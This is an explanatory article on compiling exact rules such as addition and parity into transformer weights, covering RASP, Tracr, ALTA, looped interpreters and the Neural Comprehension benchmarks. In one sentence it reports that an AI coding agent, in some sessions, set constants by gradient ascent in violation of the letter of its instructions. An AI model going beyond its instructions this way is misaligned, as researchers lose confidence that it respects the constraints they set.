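# Compiling rules into neural modules inside pretrained transformers

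## What it means to compile a rule into a pretrained model

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. Its weights, often billions of numbers, determine what it computes. Developers set the weights by training the network rather than by choosing each one by hand. They run the network over an enormous body of text and adjust the weights a little at a time so that the real continuation gets a higher probability.

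If a person can state a rule exactly, such as the column method for adding two numbers, that person or a program can work out a set of weights that carries out the rule. This is called compiling the rule into a network, by analogy with the compilers that turn source code into machine instructions. A *compiled module* is a piece of network made this way, and the *host model* is the pretrained language model that receives it.

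Researchers first compiled small standalone networks, mostly with RASP (a programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer) and Tracr (a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights). Putting a compiled module into a model that must also write ordinary prose is harder, because the module has to work with the model's existing number format, scaling and output mechanism.

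### From "68+57=" to "125"

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) describe the standard design in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. A short arithmetic problem is enough to show what each part does.

The text first becomes a sequence of *tokens*, the units in the model's fixed vocabulary. Qwen and Gemma models give every digit its own token, so "68+57=" becomes six tokens. IBM's Granite 4.2 groups one to three digits into a token (Sah, 2026, *A CPU Inside an LLM*), so 68 can be a single token. How digits are grouped matters for arithmetic. OpenAI's GPT-5 splits long numbers into groups of three from the left, so 1234 becomes 123 and 4, and the place value of 123 depends on how many digits follow it. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) found in *AI-rithmetic* that GPT-5 added long numbers more accurately when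 their length was a multiple of three.

An *embedding* table then replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, gives the sizes for one small open model, Qwen3.5-0.8B: 1,024 numbers per vector, 24 layers and a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens. The vector at each token position is the start of that position's *residual stream*. Layers do not replace this vector. They add to it, which Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write as

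$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{MLP}}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$ and the two $\Delta$ terms are what the layer's two halves contribute.

*Attention* moves information between positions. Each attention head computes a score for every position up to the current one, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one (an operation called softmax), and adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to the current vector. The scores can depend on position as well as content; otherwise 68 and 86 would look the same. In the sum, one head at the "=" sign could put almost all its weight on the 8 and another on the 7. After that, the vector at "=" contains both ones digits. (Some newer models, Qwen3.5 among them, use a recurrent mechanism instead of ordinary attention in most layers.)

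The *MLP* (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the vector's entries, passes it through a nonlinear function, and adds a fixed direction to the stream, scaled by the output. An engineer might compute the carry with a neuron, or a small group of them, that stays near zero until the two digits total at least 10. Trained models seem to compute it less sharply. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) ties their errors to a continuous carry signal.

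Before each half-layer, and again before the output, comes *normalisation*, which keeps the size of the vectors under control. The common variant, RMSNorm, divides a vector $z$ of $d$ entries by its root-mean-square size and multiplies each entry by a learned weight $w$:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(z) = w \odot \frac{z}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\lVert z\rVert^2 + \varepsilon}}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Trained weights already suit this step because it was present during training, but it causes problems for a compiler. Before a carry of exactly 1 in the residual stream reaches the next computation, the step multiplies it by a factor that depends on everything else in the vector. Sah reports that this factor varies more than 250-fold.

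After the last layer, an *unembedding* matrix turns the vector at "=" into one score per vocabulary token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If "1" has the highest probability, the software appends it and runs the network again to get "2", then "5". The network therefore produces the answer left to right, although column addition works right to left. To produce the "2", it must compute the carry from 8 + 7 before it produces the "5". In a longer sum, the carry can come from many columns away. A model can avoid this problem by writing out intermediate steps first (*chain of thought*), but that takes many more tokens.

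### Why next-token training need not produce the rule

In a *symbolic operation*, a rule determines the one right answer for every valid input. Examples are addition, reversing a string, and parity (whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s). The valid inputs may be limited, for example to integers of up to six digits, but an implementation must give the right answer for all of them.

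Next-token training rewards a network for matching its training text. Two functions that agree on all of that text get the same reward, however much they differ elsewhere. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Suppose someone has only added numbers below 57. Their answers fit addition, but they fit equally well with "quus", an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. Those answers give no reason to choose 125 over 5 as the answer to 68 + 57.

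A network might learn a function that adds correctly at the lengths common in training but becomes unreliable beyond them, which is a more realistic worry than its learning quus. Longer numbers are a good test because, as Barman and colleagues point out, they change the size of the input but not the rule. In their experiments, the trained models were near perfect on lengths within the training range, but their accuracy collapsed beyond it. *Length generalisation* is accuracy on inputs longer than any in training or development. It is one case of *out-of-distribution* performance, meaning performance on inputs that differ systematically from the examples used to build the system. Other cases include decimals, unfamiliar wording, and sums like 9999 + 1 where a carry runs through every column.

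The Kripke argument shows that examples alone don't determine which function a network learns, but it leaves open whether training can produce the right one. *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (2026) reports a small trained model that reached over 80% accuracy on arithmetic problems outside its training examples. That looks like more than recall, but a system that had the rule and executed it reliably would not miss up to a fifth of the problems. Mohsenvand's result is stronger. He trained Qwen3.5-0.8B on all 2,446 single steps of pencil-and-paper arithmetic, checked every one, and proved that correctness on those steps implies correct answers at any length. However, ordinary software outside the network lays out the digits and chooses which three cells the model gets at each step.

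A few thousand correct sums don't establish that a compiled module implements addition either. But the module was compiled from a program that someone can inspect and perhaps prove correct, though bugs or rounding error could still make the module give wrong answers.

### How good language models are at arithmetic now

The strongest models are very good at arithmetic without tools if they can reason at length. On 31 October 2026, Mohsenvand gave ten language models 220 problems, with up to 32,768 tokens for the reasoning and answer combined. The addition problems used numbers of 10 to 1,000 digits, and the multiplication problems used numbers of 2 to 20 digits. The table shows how many exact answers six of the models gave, out of 20 in each column except the last.

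| Model | 100-digit sums | 300-digit sums | 1,000-digit sums | 20-digit products | All 220 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 217 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 19 | 17 | 20 | 216 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 18 | 9 | 20 | 207 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19 | 18 | 2 | 20 | 199 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 8 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 121 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B (no reasoning) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 23 |

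Each model had one try per problem, so the difference between 217 and 216 isn't meaningful. The three frontier models made no errors on products. Most of Gemini's failures happened because it ran out of tokens, but GPT-6.1 Sol's three wrong answers were complete replies that looked just like its right ones.

Small models that have to answer immediately do far worse. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five small open models 16,991 multiplication problems and allowed no intermediate steps. The largest problems were three digits by four, and over half were no larger than two digits by two. Accuracy ranged from 25% for Llama-3.2-3B to 61% for Qwen3.5-0.8B. Gemma-4-E2B got 40% of the two-by-two products right and under 1% of the three-by-four ones.

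Older results describe a different situation. Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2023) motivated *Mastering Symbolic Operations* with a plot showing that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 became less accurate at addition as sums grew towards 30 digits. As late as February 2026, Bie and colleagues reported that GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all lost accuracy well before 100 digits when the prompt asked for just the answer. A general inability to add is no longer a good reason to compile addition into a language model, but narrower reasons remain: small hosts still fail, long reasoning uses extra tokens, and high accuracy on a sample doesn't guarantee a correct answer on the next input.

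### Three ways to join a module to a host

In an *output takeover*, the module runs next to the host and supplies some of the output tokens. For example, Neural Comprehension, a system by Weng and colleagues, combines the host's and module's scores in one list and picks the token with the highest score. The module gives its chosen token a score of 1 and the host's scores are all below 1, so the module's token is picked whenever the module is switched on. A correct answer shows that the module works and that it was switched on at the right time, but the host need not have changed. In *Tracr-Injection*, Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025) object that if handwritten rules control the switch, it's unclear what advantage this has over running external code.

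Their own alternative, *imitation*, is to compile a program into a small transformer, then train GPT-2-large so that a linear map of its residual stream matches the compiled model's, layer by layer. In a related arrangement, the compiled module stays in place and the host learns to feed it inputs and use its results. Imitation puts the ability in the host's own weights, but it does so through gradient training, so the result may only approximate the program.

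*Insertion* places the compiled weights inside the host's own computation. Rivadeneira Quintero (2026), in *Don't Train It, Write It*, had an AI coding agent add new attention heads and MLP neurons to existing layers of small Qwen and Gemma models. A *gate*, a number computed from the residual stream, multiplies the output of nearly every added group and is exactly zero unless a trigger is present. Sah instead lengthens the residual stream, adding 1,140 entries for six-digit arithmetic in Granite 4.2 3B. The boundary between insertion and output takeover is not sharp. One of Rivadeneira Quintero's modules turns on in response to its task's system prompt, so its gate acts as a switch even though it sits inside the network.

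Imitation and insertion both put the host's other behaviour at risk, and the usual measure of the damage is the *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence). At a given point in a text, let $p_0(v)$ be the original model's probability for token $v$ and $p(v)$ the changed model's. Then

$$\text{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p) = \sum_v p_0(v)\,\log\frac{p_0(v)}{p(v)}$$

and researchers average this over many positions. It is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. If the original model splits its probability evenly between two words and the changed model splits it 60 to 40, the divergence is about 0.02 (with natural logarithms). Vergara-Browne and Soto use it during training, as a penalty that holds the host near its original behaviour. Rivadeneira Quintero uses it as a test afterwards, and found exactly zero over 1,023,000 tokens of Wikipedia text for the two models that combined several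 modules. A zero like that covers only the text in the test. Encyclopedia articles rarely resemble the task, and text that does resemble it is where a gate is most likely to open by mistake.

### What "without training data" can mean

Papers in this area often say they add an ability without training or without data, which can mean at least three different things.

The most common claim is that there was *no gradient training*, meaning that nobody adjusted the weights by backpropagation, the standard procedure for working out how each weight should change to reduce the error. Weights set without gradients can still depend on data. For example, someone could fit them to a thousand solved sums by least squares without computing a gradient. Weng and colleagues have a tool that prompts a language model for 20 candidate programs, compiles them, and keeps those that give the right outputs on supplied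 examples, so the examples determine which weights are kept even though no gradient is involved.

A stricter claim is that *no task examples went into the weights*. Rivadeneira Quintero makes a careful version of this claim, that no weight was fitted to the answers of task examples. The agent had practice problems, could run the model on them in up to 50 batches, and could request its accuracy on a hidden validation set. It also used statistics of the host's internal activity to learn how the host represents digits. In 13 of 55 sessions, it set some design constants by a form of gradient ascent, which violated the letter of its instructions but used no answers. So a method can satisfy this claim without strictly satisfying the one about gradients.

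The strictest claim is that the person, agent or program doing the work saw *no task examples at all*. Sah's compiler comes close. Its inputs are the host's weights, facts about the tokenizer, and at most two numbers per layer, plus one more, that record the typical size of the residual stream on unlabelled text. (Sah also describes a way to estimate these numbers from the weights alone.) But this covers only the compiler's inputs, and anyone who debugs a compiler by running sums through the finished model has seen task examples, even if no answer is used to calculate a weight.

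## Constructions and proofs: programs turned into transformer weights

To compile a rule, someone first has to write it in a form that a transformer can carry out. A transformer can use only attention and MLPs, and it applies them a fixed number of times, whereas an ordinary program can loop over its input any number of times. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a programming language that only allows programs that respect these constraints.

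### RASP's three operations

Every value in a RASP program is either a sequence as long as the input or a table comparing two such sequences. The program starts with `tokens`, the input itself, and `indices`, the positions 0, 1, 2 and so on.

An *element-wise* operation applies a function at each position separately. For example, `indices + 1` turns 0, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3.

*Select* takes a sequence of keys, a sequence of queries and a comparison, and applies the comparison to every pair of key and query. It produces a table of trues and falses with one row per query and one column per key. If the keys are 0, 1, 2, the queries are 1, 2, 3 and the comparison is "less than", the first row selects one position, the second two and the third all three.

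*Aggregate* takes a table $S$ of this kind (with 1 for true and 0 for false) and a sequence of numbers $v$, and averages the selected numbers in each row:

$$\text{aggregate}(S, v)_i = \frac{\sum_j S_{ij}\, v_j}{\sum_j S_{ij}}$$

With the table above, the numbers 10, 20, 30 become 10, 15, 20. RASP uses an average because an attention head's weights always sum to one, which prevents the head from adding up values directly.

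If a row selects just one position, the average is the value at that position, so aggregate can also move tokens around. To reverse a string, a program selects, for each position, the one equally far from the other end and copies its token. This requires the string's length, which an earlier aggregate computes, so the program needs two layers of attention. Weiss and colleagues checked such predictions by training transformers of different sizes. Two-layer networks reversed strings with 99.9% accuracy on average, compared with 23.1% for one-layer networks. The prediction didn't hold for sorting, where the RASP program needs two layers but trained networks did about as well with one, apparently by exploiting the task's small alphabet. So a RASP program shows how many layers are enough, but a cleverer solution might need fewer.

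### From a program to weight matrices

Weiss and colleagues worked out which heads and layers a program needs but left the actual weights for later work. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, built a compiler that fills them in. (They mainly wanted networks with known workings on which to test interpretability tools.)

Tracr first turns the program into a graph of operations. The user sets the vocabulary and the maximum input length in advance, so Tracr can list every value that each intermediate result might take. It gives each intermediate result its own entries in the residual stream. A result with a limited set of possible values gets one entry per value, with a 1 in the entry for the current value and 0 in the others (a *one-hot* encoding). A result that is an ordinary number can use a single entry.

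The compiler turns a select into the part of an attention head that computes scores. If $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the vectors at two positions, the score is $x_i W_{QK}\, x_j^\top$, where $W_{QK}$ is the product of the head's query and key weights. If the query at position $i$ has value $a$ and the key at position $j$ has value $b$, the score is the entry of $W_{QK}$ in row $a$ and column $b$, because both encodings are one-hot. The compiler can write the truth table of the comparison into the matrix, with a large number for true and zero for false. Softmax then divides nearly all of the attention equally among the selected positions. If the large number is 10, an unselected position gets about 1/22,000 of the weight of a selected one.

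The same head implements an aggregate with a second matrix, $W_{OV}$, which reads the relevant entries at every position and writes their weighted average to the entries reserved for the result.

Tracr turns element-wise operations into MLPs. For one-hot inputs, the MLP is a lookup table. For ordinary numbers, the MLP approximates the function with straight-line pieces, using *ReLU* neurons, which output zero below a threshold and rise in a straight line above it.

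Finally, Tracr assigns the pieces to layers so that each operation comes after the ones it depends on, and assembles the matrices. The compiled models are small but wasteful. A program that computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x" compiles to a transformer with a residual stream of 14 numbers, 12 of which only encode the input. Half of the transformer's attention and MLP layers do nothing, because Tracr has to alternate the two types even when the program doesn't need both.

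### Parity of "1 0 1 1"

The string "1 0 1 1" contains three 1s. Three is odd, so the parity is 1. Here is a RASP program that computes it, with the value at each position on the right:

```
everything = select(1, 1, ==)
mean   = aggregate(everything, tokens)                      # 3/4
length = 1 / aggregate(everything, indicator(indices == 0)) # 4
count  = mean * length                                      # 3
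parity = count % 2                                          # 1
```

The selector picks every position, so each of the four digits gets an attention weight of 1/4 and the first aggregate is (1 + 0 + 1 + 1)/4 = 3/4. The mean alone can't determine the parity, since "1 1 1 0 1 1 1 0" also has a mean of 3/4 but contains six 1s. The program also needs the length. The second aggregate averages a sequence that is 1 at the first position and 0 everywhere else, which gives 1/4, and the inverse of 1/4 is the length, 4. Multiplying 3/4 by 4 gives the number of 1s, 3, which is odd, so the output is 1.

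Both aggregates use the same selector, so one attention head can do both, and the remaining steps are element-wise. (In most language models only the last position can attend to all four digits, but that's where the model has to produce the answer anyway.)

RASP also has a more direct way to count. Suppose every input starts with a marker token, and a head selects the marker along with every 1. On this string it selects four positions, so the marker gets 1/4 of the attention, and the number of 1s is 1 ÷ (1/4) − 1 = 3. Tracr builds in this kind of count as an operation.

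The figure that Weng and colleagues use to explain their parity module leaves out the string's length, which is needed to turn a mean into a sum. For the example "1 0", the figure's aggregate step returns the sum of the digits, 1, at both positions, but RASP's aggregate would return their mean, 1/2. The last step outputs 0 if its input is divisible by two and 1 otherwise. Applied to the mean, it would output 1 for every string that contains a 1, because a number between 0 and 1 is divisible by two only if it is 0. That output is correct for "1 0" but wrong for "1 1". The mistake is probably only in the illustration, since Weng and colleagues measured very high accuracy for the module itself.

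### Programs that repeat steps

A compiled RASP program can't repeat a step until some condition is met, because the compiler fixes the number of layers before the program receives any input. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) added loops by compiling to a transformer whose layers all share the same weights. Each additional layer repeats the same step, and the program can specify when to stop.

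Their parity program passes a running result from left to right. Each position starts with its own digit, and the first also starts with a flag that marks it as done. In every layer, each position reads its left neighbour's result and flag. If the neighbour is done and the position isn't, the position combines the neighbour's result with its own digit and sets its own flag. For "1 0 1 1", the stored values go from 1 0 1 1 to 1 1 1 1 after one layer and to 1 1 0 1 after two. The third layer leaves them unchanged but marks the last position as done, with a result of 1. An input of $N$ digits takes $N-1$ layers, which is much slower than the averaging program, but the parity program doesn't have to track fractions.

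ALTA also saves neurons by storing a list of rules and using one neuron for each, whereas Tracr's lookup tables need an entry for every combination of inputs. To check whether five letters form one of 1,000 known words, a complete table would need 26⁵ entries, or about 11.9 million, while ALTA would need only 1,000 rules. Shaw and colleagues also used ALTA to write programs for adding numbers of any length and for SCAN, a benchmark that tests whether a model can combine familiar commands in new ways.

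In Tracr and ALTA, the weights contain one particular program. The weights can instead contain an interpreter that takes the program as input. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (Giannou, Rajput and colleagues, 2023) takes this approach, dividing the input sequence into a list of commands, a memory and a scratchpad. Each pass through the layers executes one instruction, and the network's output becomes its next input.

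Their simplest machine has a single instruction, SUBLEQ, which takes three addresses A, B and C. It subtracts the number at A from the number at B and stores the result at B. If the result is zero or less, the program jumps to instruction C. Otherwise it continues with the next instruction. This is enough to write any program, although not conveniently. For example, to add $x$ to $y$, a program can subtract $x$ from a cell that holds 0, which leaves $-x$ there, and then subtract that cell from $y$. The interpreter needs 9 layers, and the more elaborate machines, for tasks such as inverting a matrix, need 13. A longer program needs more passes and more space in the input, but no more layers.

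*Loom* (Turkcan, 2026) extends this design to 22 types of instruction in 8 layers and adds a compiler for a subset of C. All the weights come from formulas. The default version has 4.7 million parameters and can hold programs of up to 928 instructions. A Sudoku solver uses 284 instructions, and a playable version of Snake uses 210.

Loom stores every bit as +1 or −1, including the address of each column. To fetch the next instruction, an attention head multiplies each bit of the program counter by the corresponding bit of each column's address and adds up the products. With ten-bit addresses, a matching column scores 10 and a column that differs in one bit scores 8. Loom multiplies the scores by 10 before the softmax, so columns with the wrong address get almost no weight.

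All 22 instructions share one layer that does subtraction. Its neurons calculate the result exactly, without a separate borrowing step for each bit. To find the result bit with place value $P$ in $a - b$, the layer keeps only the bits of $a$ and $b$ with place value $P$ or lower and subtracts the two resulting numbers. Their difference $D$ lies between $-(2P-1)$ and $2P-1$. The result bit is 1 if $D$ is between $P$ and $2P-1$ or between $-P$ and $-1$, and 0 otherwise. For 5 − 3, or 101 − 011 in binary, the bit with place value 2 depends on the last two digits of each number, 01 and 11, so $D = 1 - 3 = -2$ and the bit is 1. The other two bits are 0, which gives 010, or 2.

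Testing which range $D$ falls in takes three yes-or-no steps, and each step takes two ReLU neurons, because for any whole number $t$

$$\text{ReLU}(t+1) - \text{ReLU}(t) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } t \ge 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } t < 0 \end{cases}$$

So six neurons per bit are enough. Turkcan proved that this works for numbers of any fixed width and checked all 65,536 pairs of 8-bit numbers. But the proof assumes the inputs are exactly +1 or −1. If $t$ drifts to −0.5, the two neurons give 0.5, which is neither yes nor no. Loom's last layer therefore resets stored bits to exactly ±1 after every instruction, if they have drifted by no more than 0.1.

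### Percepta's WebAssembly interpreter

On 11 March 2026 the AI company Percepta announced a transformer that runs WebAssembly, a low-level instruction set that C and C++ code can compile to. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) describes a network with 7 layers, vectors of 36 numbers and 18 attention heads per layer. The network writes a trace of the computation one token at a time, using at most five tokens per instruction. It recovers the current state by attending to earlier tokens, since it has no separate memory that it can overwrite. When the network adds 3 and 5, the trace records 3 going onto a stack, then 5, then the 8 that replaces them.

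Such a machine constantly has to look up what it stored at some address $i$. Each of its heads works with keys and queries of only two numbers, and that turns out to be enough. Let the key for address $j$ be $(2j, -j^2)$ and the query for address $i$ be $(i, 1)$. The attention score is then

$$2ij - j^2 = i^2 - (i - j)^2$$

which is highest when $j = i$. (The second number has a positive sign in the announcement. That must be a typo, as the score would then keep growing with $j$.) The network takes the value with the highest score instead of a softmax mixture. Two values with the same score get averaged, so an interpreter also needs some way to prefer the most recent value stored at an address.

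Tzamos computes running totals, such as the number of items on the stack, with the trick from the parity example. A head averages over all earlier tokens, and multiplying the average by the number of tokens gives the sum.

With ordinary attention, each new token requires a comparison with every earlier one, so generating a trace of a million tokens becomes very slow. Finding the best match for a two-number query is a standard problem in computational geometry, and known data structures solve it in time proportional to the logarithm of the number of tokens. Tzamos reports over 30,000 tokens per second on an ordinary processor. The system solved a famously hard Sudoku in under three minutes.

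The announcement came without code or weights, so others initially had to rebuild the system from the description. *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?* (austegard.com) describes how an AI system did this in a day and a half for a software architect with no background in machine learning. The result was an interpreter with 12 instructions and 964 compiled parameters. Its trace matched a conventional interpreter's token for token on every test program, including multiplication by repeated addition and the Fibonacci sequence. With 50,000 entries, lookups were 35 times faster than a full scan.

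The rebuild also showed that the search is fast because the score rises to a single peak and then falls. Percepta instead attributes the speed to the convex hull, the outline around all the keys, because the best match is always on it. But the keys in the lookup lie on a parabola, so every key is a corner of the hull, and limiting the search to the hull excludes none of them.

A later version, which oaustegard describes in *llm-as-computer*, has 55 instructions modelled on WebAssembly and can run 1.2 million steps in 0.56 seconds in Python. The rebuilt system is good evidence that the method works, but it is a different program from Percepta's, so it doesn't confirm Percepta's speed figures. By 25 March Percepta had published code on GitHub for compiling programs into transformer weights, which makes a direct check possible.

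The network in Percepta's announcement is an interpreter that uses vectors of 36 numbers and can't hold a conversation, although the announcement's title mentions LLMs. Tzamos leaves combining it with a general language model to future work.

| System | Where the program is | Layers | What repeats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tracr (Lindner and colleagues) | Weights | Depends on the program | Nothing |
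| ALTA (Shaw and colleagues) | Weights | One set of weights, reused | The layer |
| Looped transformer (Giannou and colleagues) | Input | 9 for SUBLEQ, up to 13 for others | The whole network, once per instruction |
| Loom (Turkcan) | Input | 8 | The whole network, once per instruction |
| Percepta's interpreter (Tzamos) | Input | 7 | The whole network, once per token |

The second column matters to anyone who wants to give a language model a new ability. If the weights contain the program, the model only has to supply the numbers. If they contain an interpreter, someone still has to write a correct program, and if the language model writes it, the program may contain the model's mistakes.

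### Input length, precision and depth

A rule like column addition works at any length, but a compiled version of it usually has a maximum length. Tracr's tables only cover the values that can occur within the chosen input length, so a table that turns a count into a parity might have entries for 0 to 40 but none for 41. ALTA's parity program works for any length, but the compiler needs the number of positions before it can build the weights. Loom has a fixed number of columns, and the default version has 1,024, with 928 for instructions, 32 for scratch space and 64 for data. Compiling a bigger network can always raise these limits.

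Limited numerical precision is harder to get around. In the averaging program for parity, one more 1 in a string of 1,000 digits changes the mean by 0.001. Many language models store numbers in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which has only 128 different values from 1/2 up to 1. The 500 counts from 500 to 999 would have to share about 128 values, so the network couldn't distinguish odd counts from even ones. Percepta's lookup has a similar problem, because the scores of neighbouring addresses differ by 1 while the scores themselves grow like $i^2$. The usual 32-bit format represents every whole number exactly only up to about 16.8 million, which is 4,096 squared. Beyond address 4,096, the lookup needs 64-bit numbers or a different arrangement of the arithmetic.

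Softmax also adds error through the 1/22,000 that each unselected position still receives. This is harmless in a short input, but if a head should select one position out of 10,000, the others together get almost a third of the attention. Giving selected positions a larger score solves this, as long as the number format can represent it.

Even with enough precision, there seem to be problems that a fixed number of layers can't solve in one pass. Complexity theorists describe this limit with a class of problems called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of simple gates can solve at every input length with the same fixed number of layers, and with a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length. Each gate outputs 1 if enough of its inputs are 1, and some gates flip that answer. *Mind The Gap* (2025), which is about compiling algorithms into neural networks,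 cites a paper whose title states how this class relates to transformers, *Saturated transformers are constant-depth threshold circuits*. "Saturated" means that attention divides its weight equally among the highest-scoring positions, as a compiled select does. The theorem also assumes limited precision for the numbers inside the network.

Addition is within this limit, even though people do it one column at a time. A column receives a carry if some column to its right has digits that total at least 10 and all the columns in between total exactly 9. A network can check this for every column at once. Parity and multiplication are also in TC⁰. Tracking five cups through a long list of swaps, where each swap changes what the next one does, is probably outside it. Nobody has proved this in general. But Giannou and colleagues point to earlier work on finite automata (simple machines that update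 a state as they read their input), which found that shallow transformers can take shortcuts for some of them. If shortcuts existed for all of them, complexity classes that most researchers believe are different would be the same.

This kind of limit describes how the required depth grows with the input. It doesn't rule out any task with a fixed maximum input length, because a large enough lookup table can solve it, though that table may be impractically large.

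Repeating layers removes the limit on depth. ALTA can run more layers for longer inputs, and the looped machines can run for as many passes as the program needs. An ordinary language model gets a similar benefit from writing out intermediate steps, because each new token means another pass through all the layers. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (2026) contains such a construction for the Word RAM, an idealised computer whose memory cells each hold $w$ bits. The transformer has a fixed number of layers and a separate group of attention heads for each line of the program. It writes out the changes to memory after each step, using a number of tokens proportional to $w$. A module that must answer immediately can't avoid the depth limit this way.

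### Whether training finds the weights, and whether a host can use them

A construction proves that suitable weights exist. If a network can add correctly with hand-set weights, its architecture isn't the reason a trained network of the same kind fails to add. But training may not find those weights. Giannou and colleagues warn that their constructions have nothing in common with how real language models learn.

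Evidence is mixed on whether training finds the solutions that RASP programs describe. When Weiss and colleagues trained networks of the sizes that their programs predicted, the best ones scored above 99% on most tasks, but their attention patterns clearly matched the program in only one of eight cases. Training often found some other solution, which may or may not be general. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) uses a restricted version of RASP to study which solutions still work on longer inputs. It starts from the premise that short RASP programs describe functions that are easy for a transformer to represent, which is at least a plausible clue to what training will find.

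The rebuild of Percepta's system compared training and compiling more directly. Before compiling the weights, the AI system spent five of its thirteen phases trying to train a network to execute the same sort of programs. The best version got 39 of 50 traces completely right. It learned to fetch both numbers from the stack but not to add them reliably, whereas the compiled weights worked straight away. The experiment was small and ran without a GPU, so a better training setup might well have succeeded, as Mohsenvand's did for single steps of pencil-and-paper arithmetic.

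Shaw and colleagues have a more general explanation for some failures. Suppose a program for addition has a rule for carrying, but none of the sums in the training set involves a carry. Deleting the rule wouldn't change any answer on the training set. They proved that in such cases the compiled network contains weights that can take any value without affecting the training predictions, so the training set can't determine them. This is true even if the training data includes every intermediate step of the correct program. In their experiments, training on intermediate steps was enough to teach the network some algorithms, but in other cases it still failed, for example because of how it represented positions.

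A construction also doesn't show that the weights would work in a pretrained host. Tracr and ALTA both leave out normalisation, which a pretrained host would apply to every compiled signal. Tracr gives every intermediate result its own entries in the residual stream, but in a pretrained model the existing layers already read and write there. Loom's attention goes in both directions, unlike that of most language models, and Percepta's fast lookups need heads with two-number keys. Anyone inserting a compiled program has to solve these problems for the particular host. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) describes limiting the width of each added layer and the number of inputs per neuron so that every calculation stays exact in the host's number format. It builds on QwenPU. Both QwenPU and the similar Qwenputer are complete processors compiled into the pretrained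 model Qwen3.5-4B.

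## Benchmark comparisons: compiled modules that take over the output

Weng and colleagues built the modules of Neural Comprehension with Tracr, a few months after the compiler appeared, and called each one a compiled neural network, or CoNN. They released a first version of the paper in April 2023 and presented the final one at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2024. The host models were three sizes of Google's T5 (60 to 770 million parameters), Tsinghua University's GLM-130B, and OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The modules covered parity, reversing a string, copying, finding the last letter of a word, addition and subtraction.

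### How the module's digit replaces the host's

Neural Comprehension outputs the highest-scoring token from the combined list of host and module scores. The module has its own, much smaller vocabulary, and gives 1 to the symbol it has computed and 0 to all the others. A switch $\beta$ multiplies the module's part of the list. The paper writes this with block matrices, but it comes to

$$\hat{i} = \underset{i}{\operatorname{argmax}} \begin{pmatrix} H_L \\ \beta H_C \end{pmatrix}_i, \qquad \beta \in \{0, 1\}$$

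where $H_L$ holds the host's scores and $H_C$ the module's. If $\beta = 0$, the module's entries are all zero and the host's favourite token wins, exactly as it would without the module. If $\beta = 1$, the module's symbol wins however confident the host is.

The paper's example is 364425 − 216582. The host gives 148843, and the right answer is 147843. The subtraction module works in two stages. It first subtracts each column separately, which gives 1, 5, −2, −1, −6, 3. A second network then adds 10 to every negative number and takes 1 from the column to its left, which gives 1, 4, 7, 8, 4, 3. In the thousands column, 4 − 6 is −2, adding 10 makes 8, and the borrow for the hundreds column leaves 7. The host's wrong digit is an 8, which is what a person would get by forgetting that last borrow. (The host may have gone wrong in some other way, of course.)

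Suppose the host has produced "14" and gives 8 a score of 0.9 as the next digit. The module gives 7 a score of 1, so the system takes the digit from the module and outputs 7. The host's weights and calculation are the same as before, and it still scores 8 highest.

One round of borrowing is enough for this problem, but 1000 − 1 needs three because the borrow has to pass through the zeros. Carries in addition can also need several rounds, so Weng and colleagues run the addition module's carry network as many times as the text has symbols. A 40-symbol sum therefore goes through the 7 layers of the column-adding network once and then the 3 layers of the carry network 40 times, for a total of 127 layers. The carry network has only 117,000 parameters. The column-adding network has 51.8 million, nearly as many as all of T5-small, and most of them are in the MLPs that serve as Tracr's lookup tables.

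The appendix also gives the parity module's code, which multiplies each digit by the string's length before averaging, so the mistake in the paper's explanatory figure is not in the module.

### What turns the switch on

A hand-written condition, not Equation 1, determines $\beta$. The main text calls this a gating mechanism that recognises when a problem needs a rule, which could suggest that the system learned to tell arithmetic from prose. For the addition module, Weng and colleagues specified that the result should come after an "=", so $\beta$ becomes 1 when the text reaches an equals sign. They recommend a learned gating network for larger modules but describe the modules in the paper as simple enough not to need one.

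The released code fits this description. In the example on Weng and colleagues' model card, a class named `NCModelForCoinFlip` joins a ready-made parity module to a T5 model that they had already fine-tuned on coin-flip problems. As its name suggests, the class is specific to those problems. They could reach the GPT models only through OpenAI's interface, so they had to simulate the gate for them. The model card still lists combining modules with such models as a future plan.

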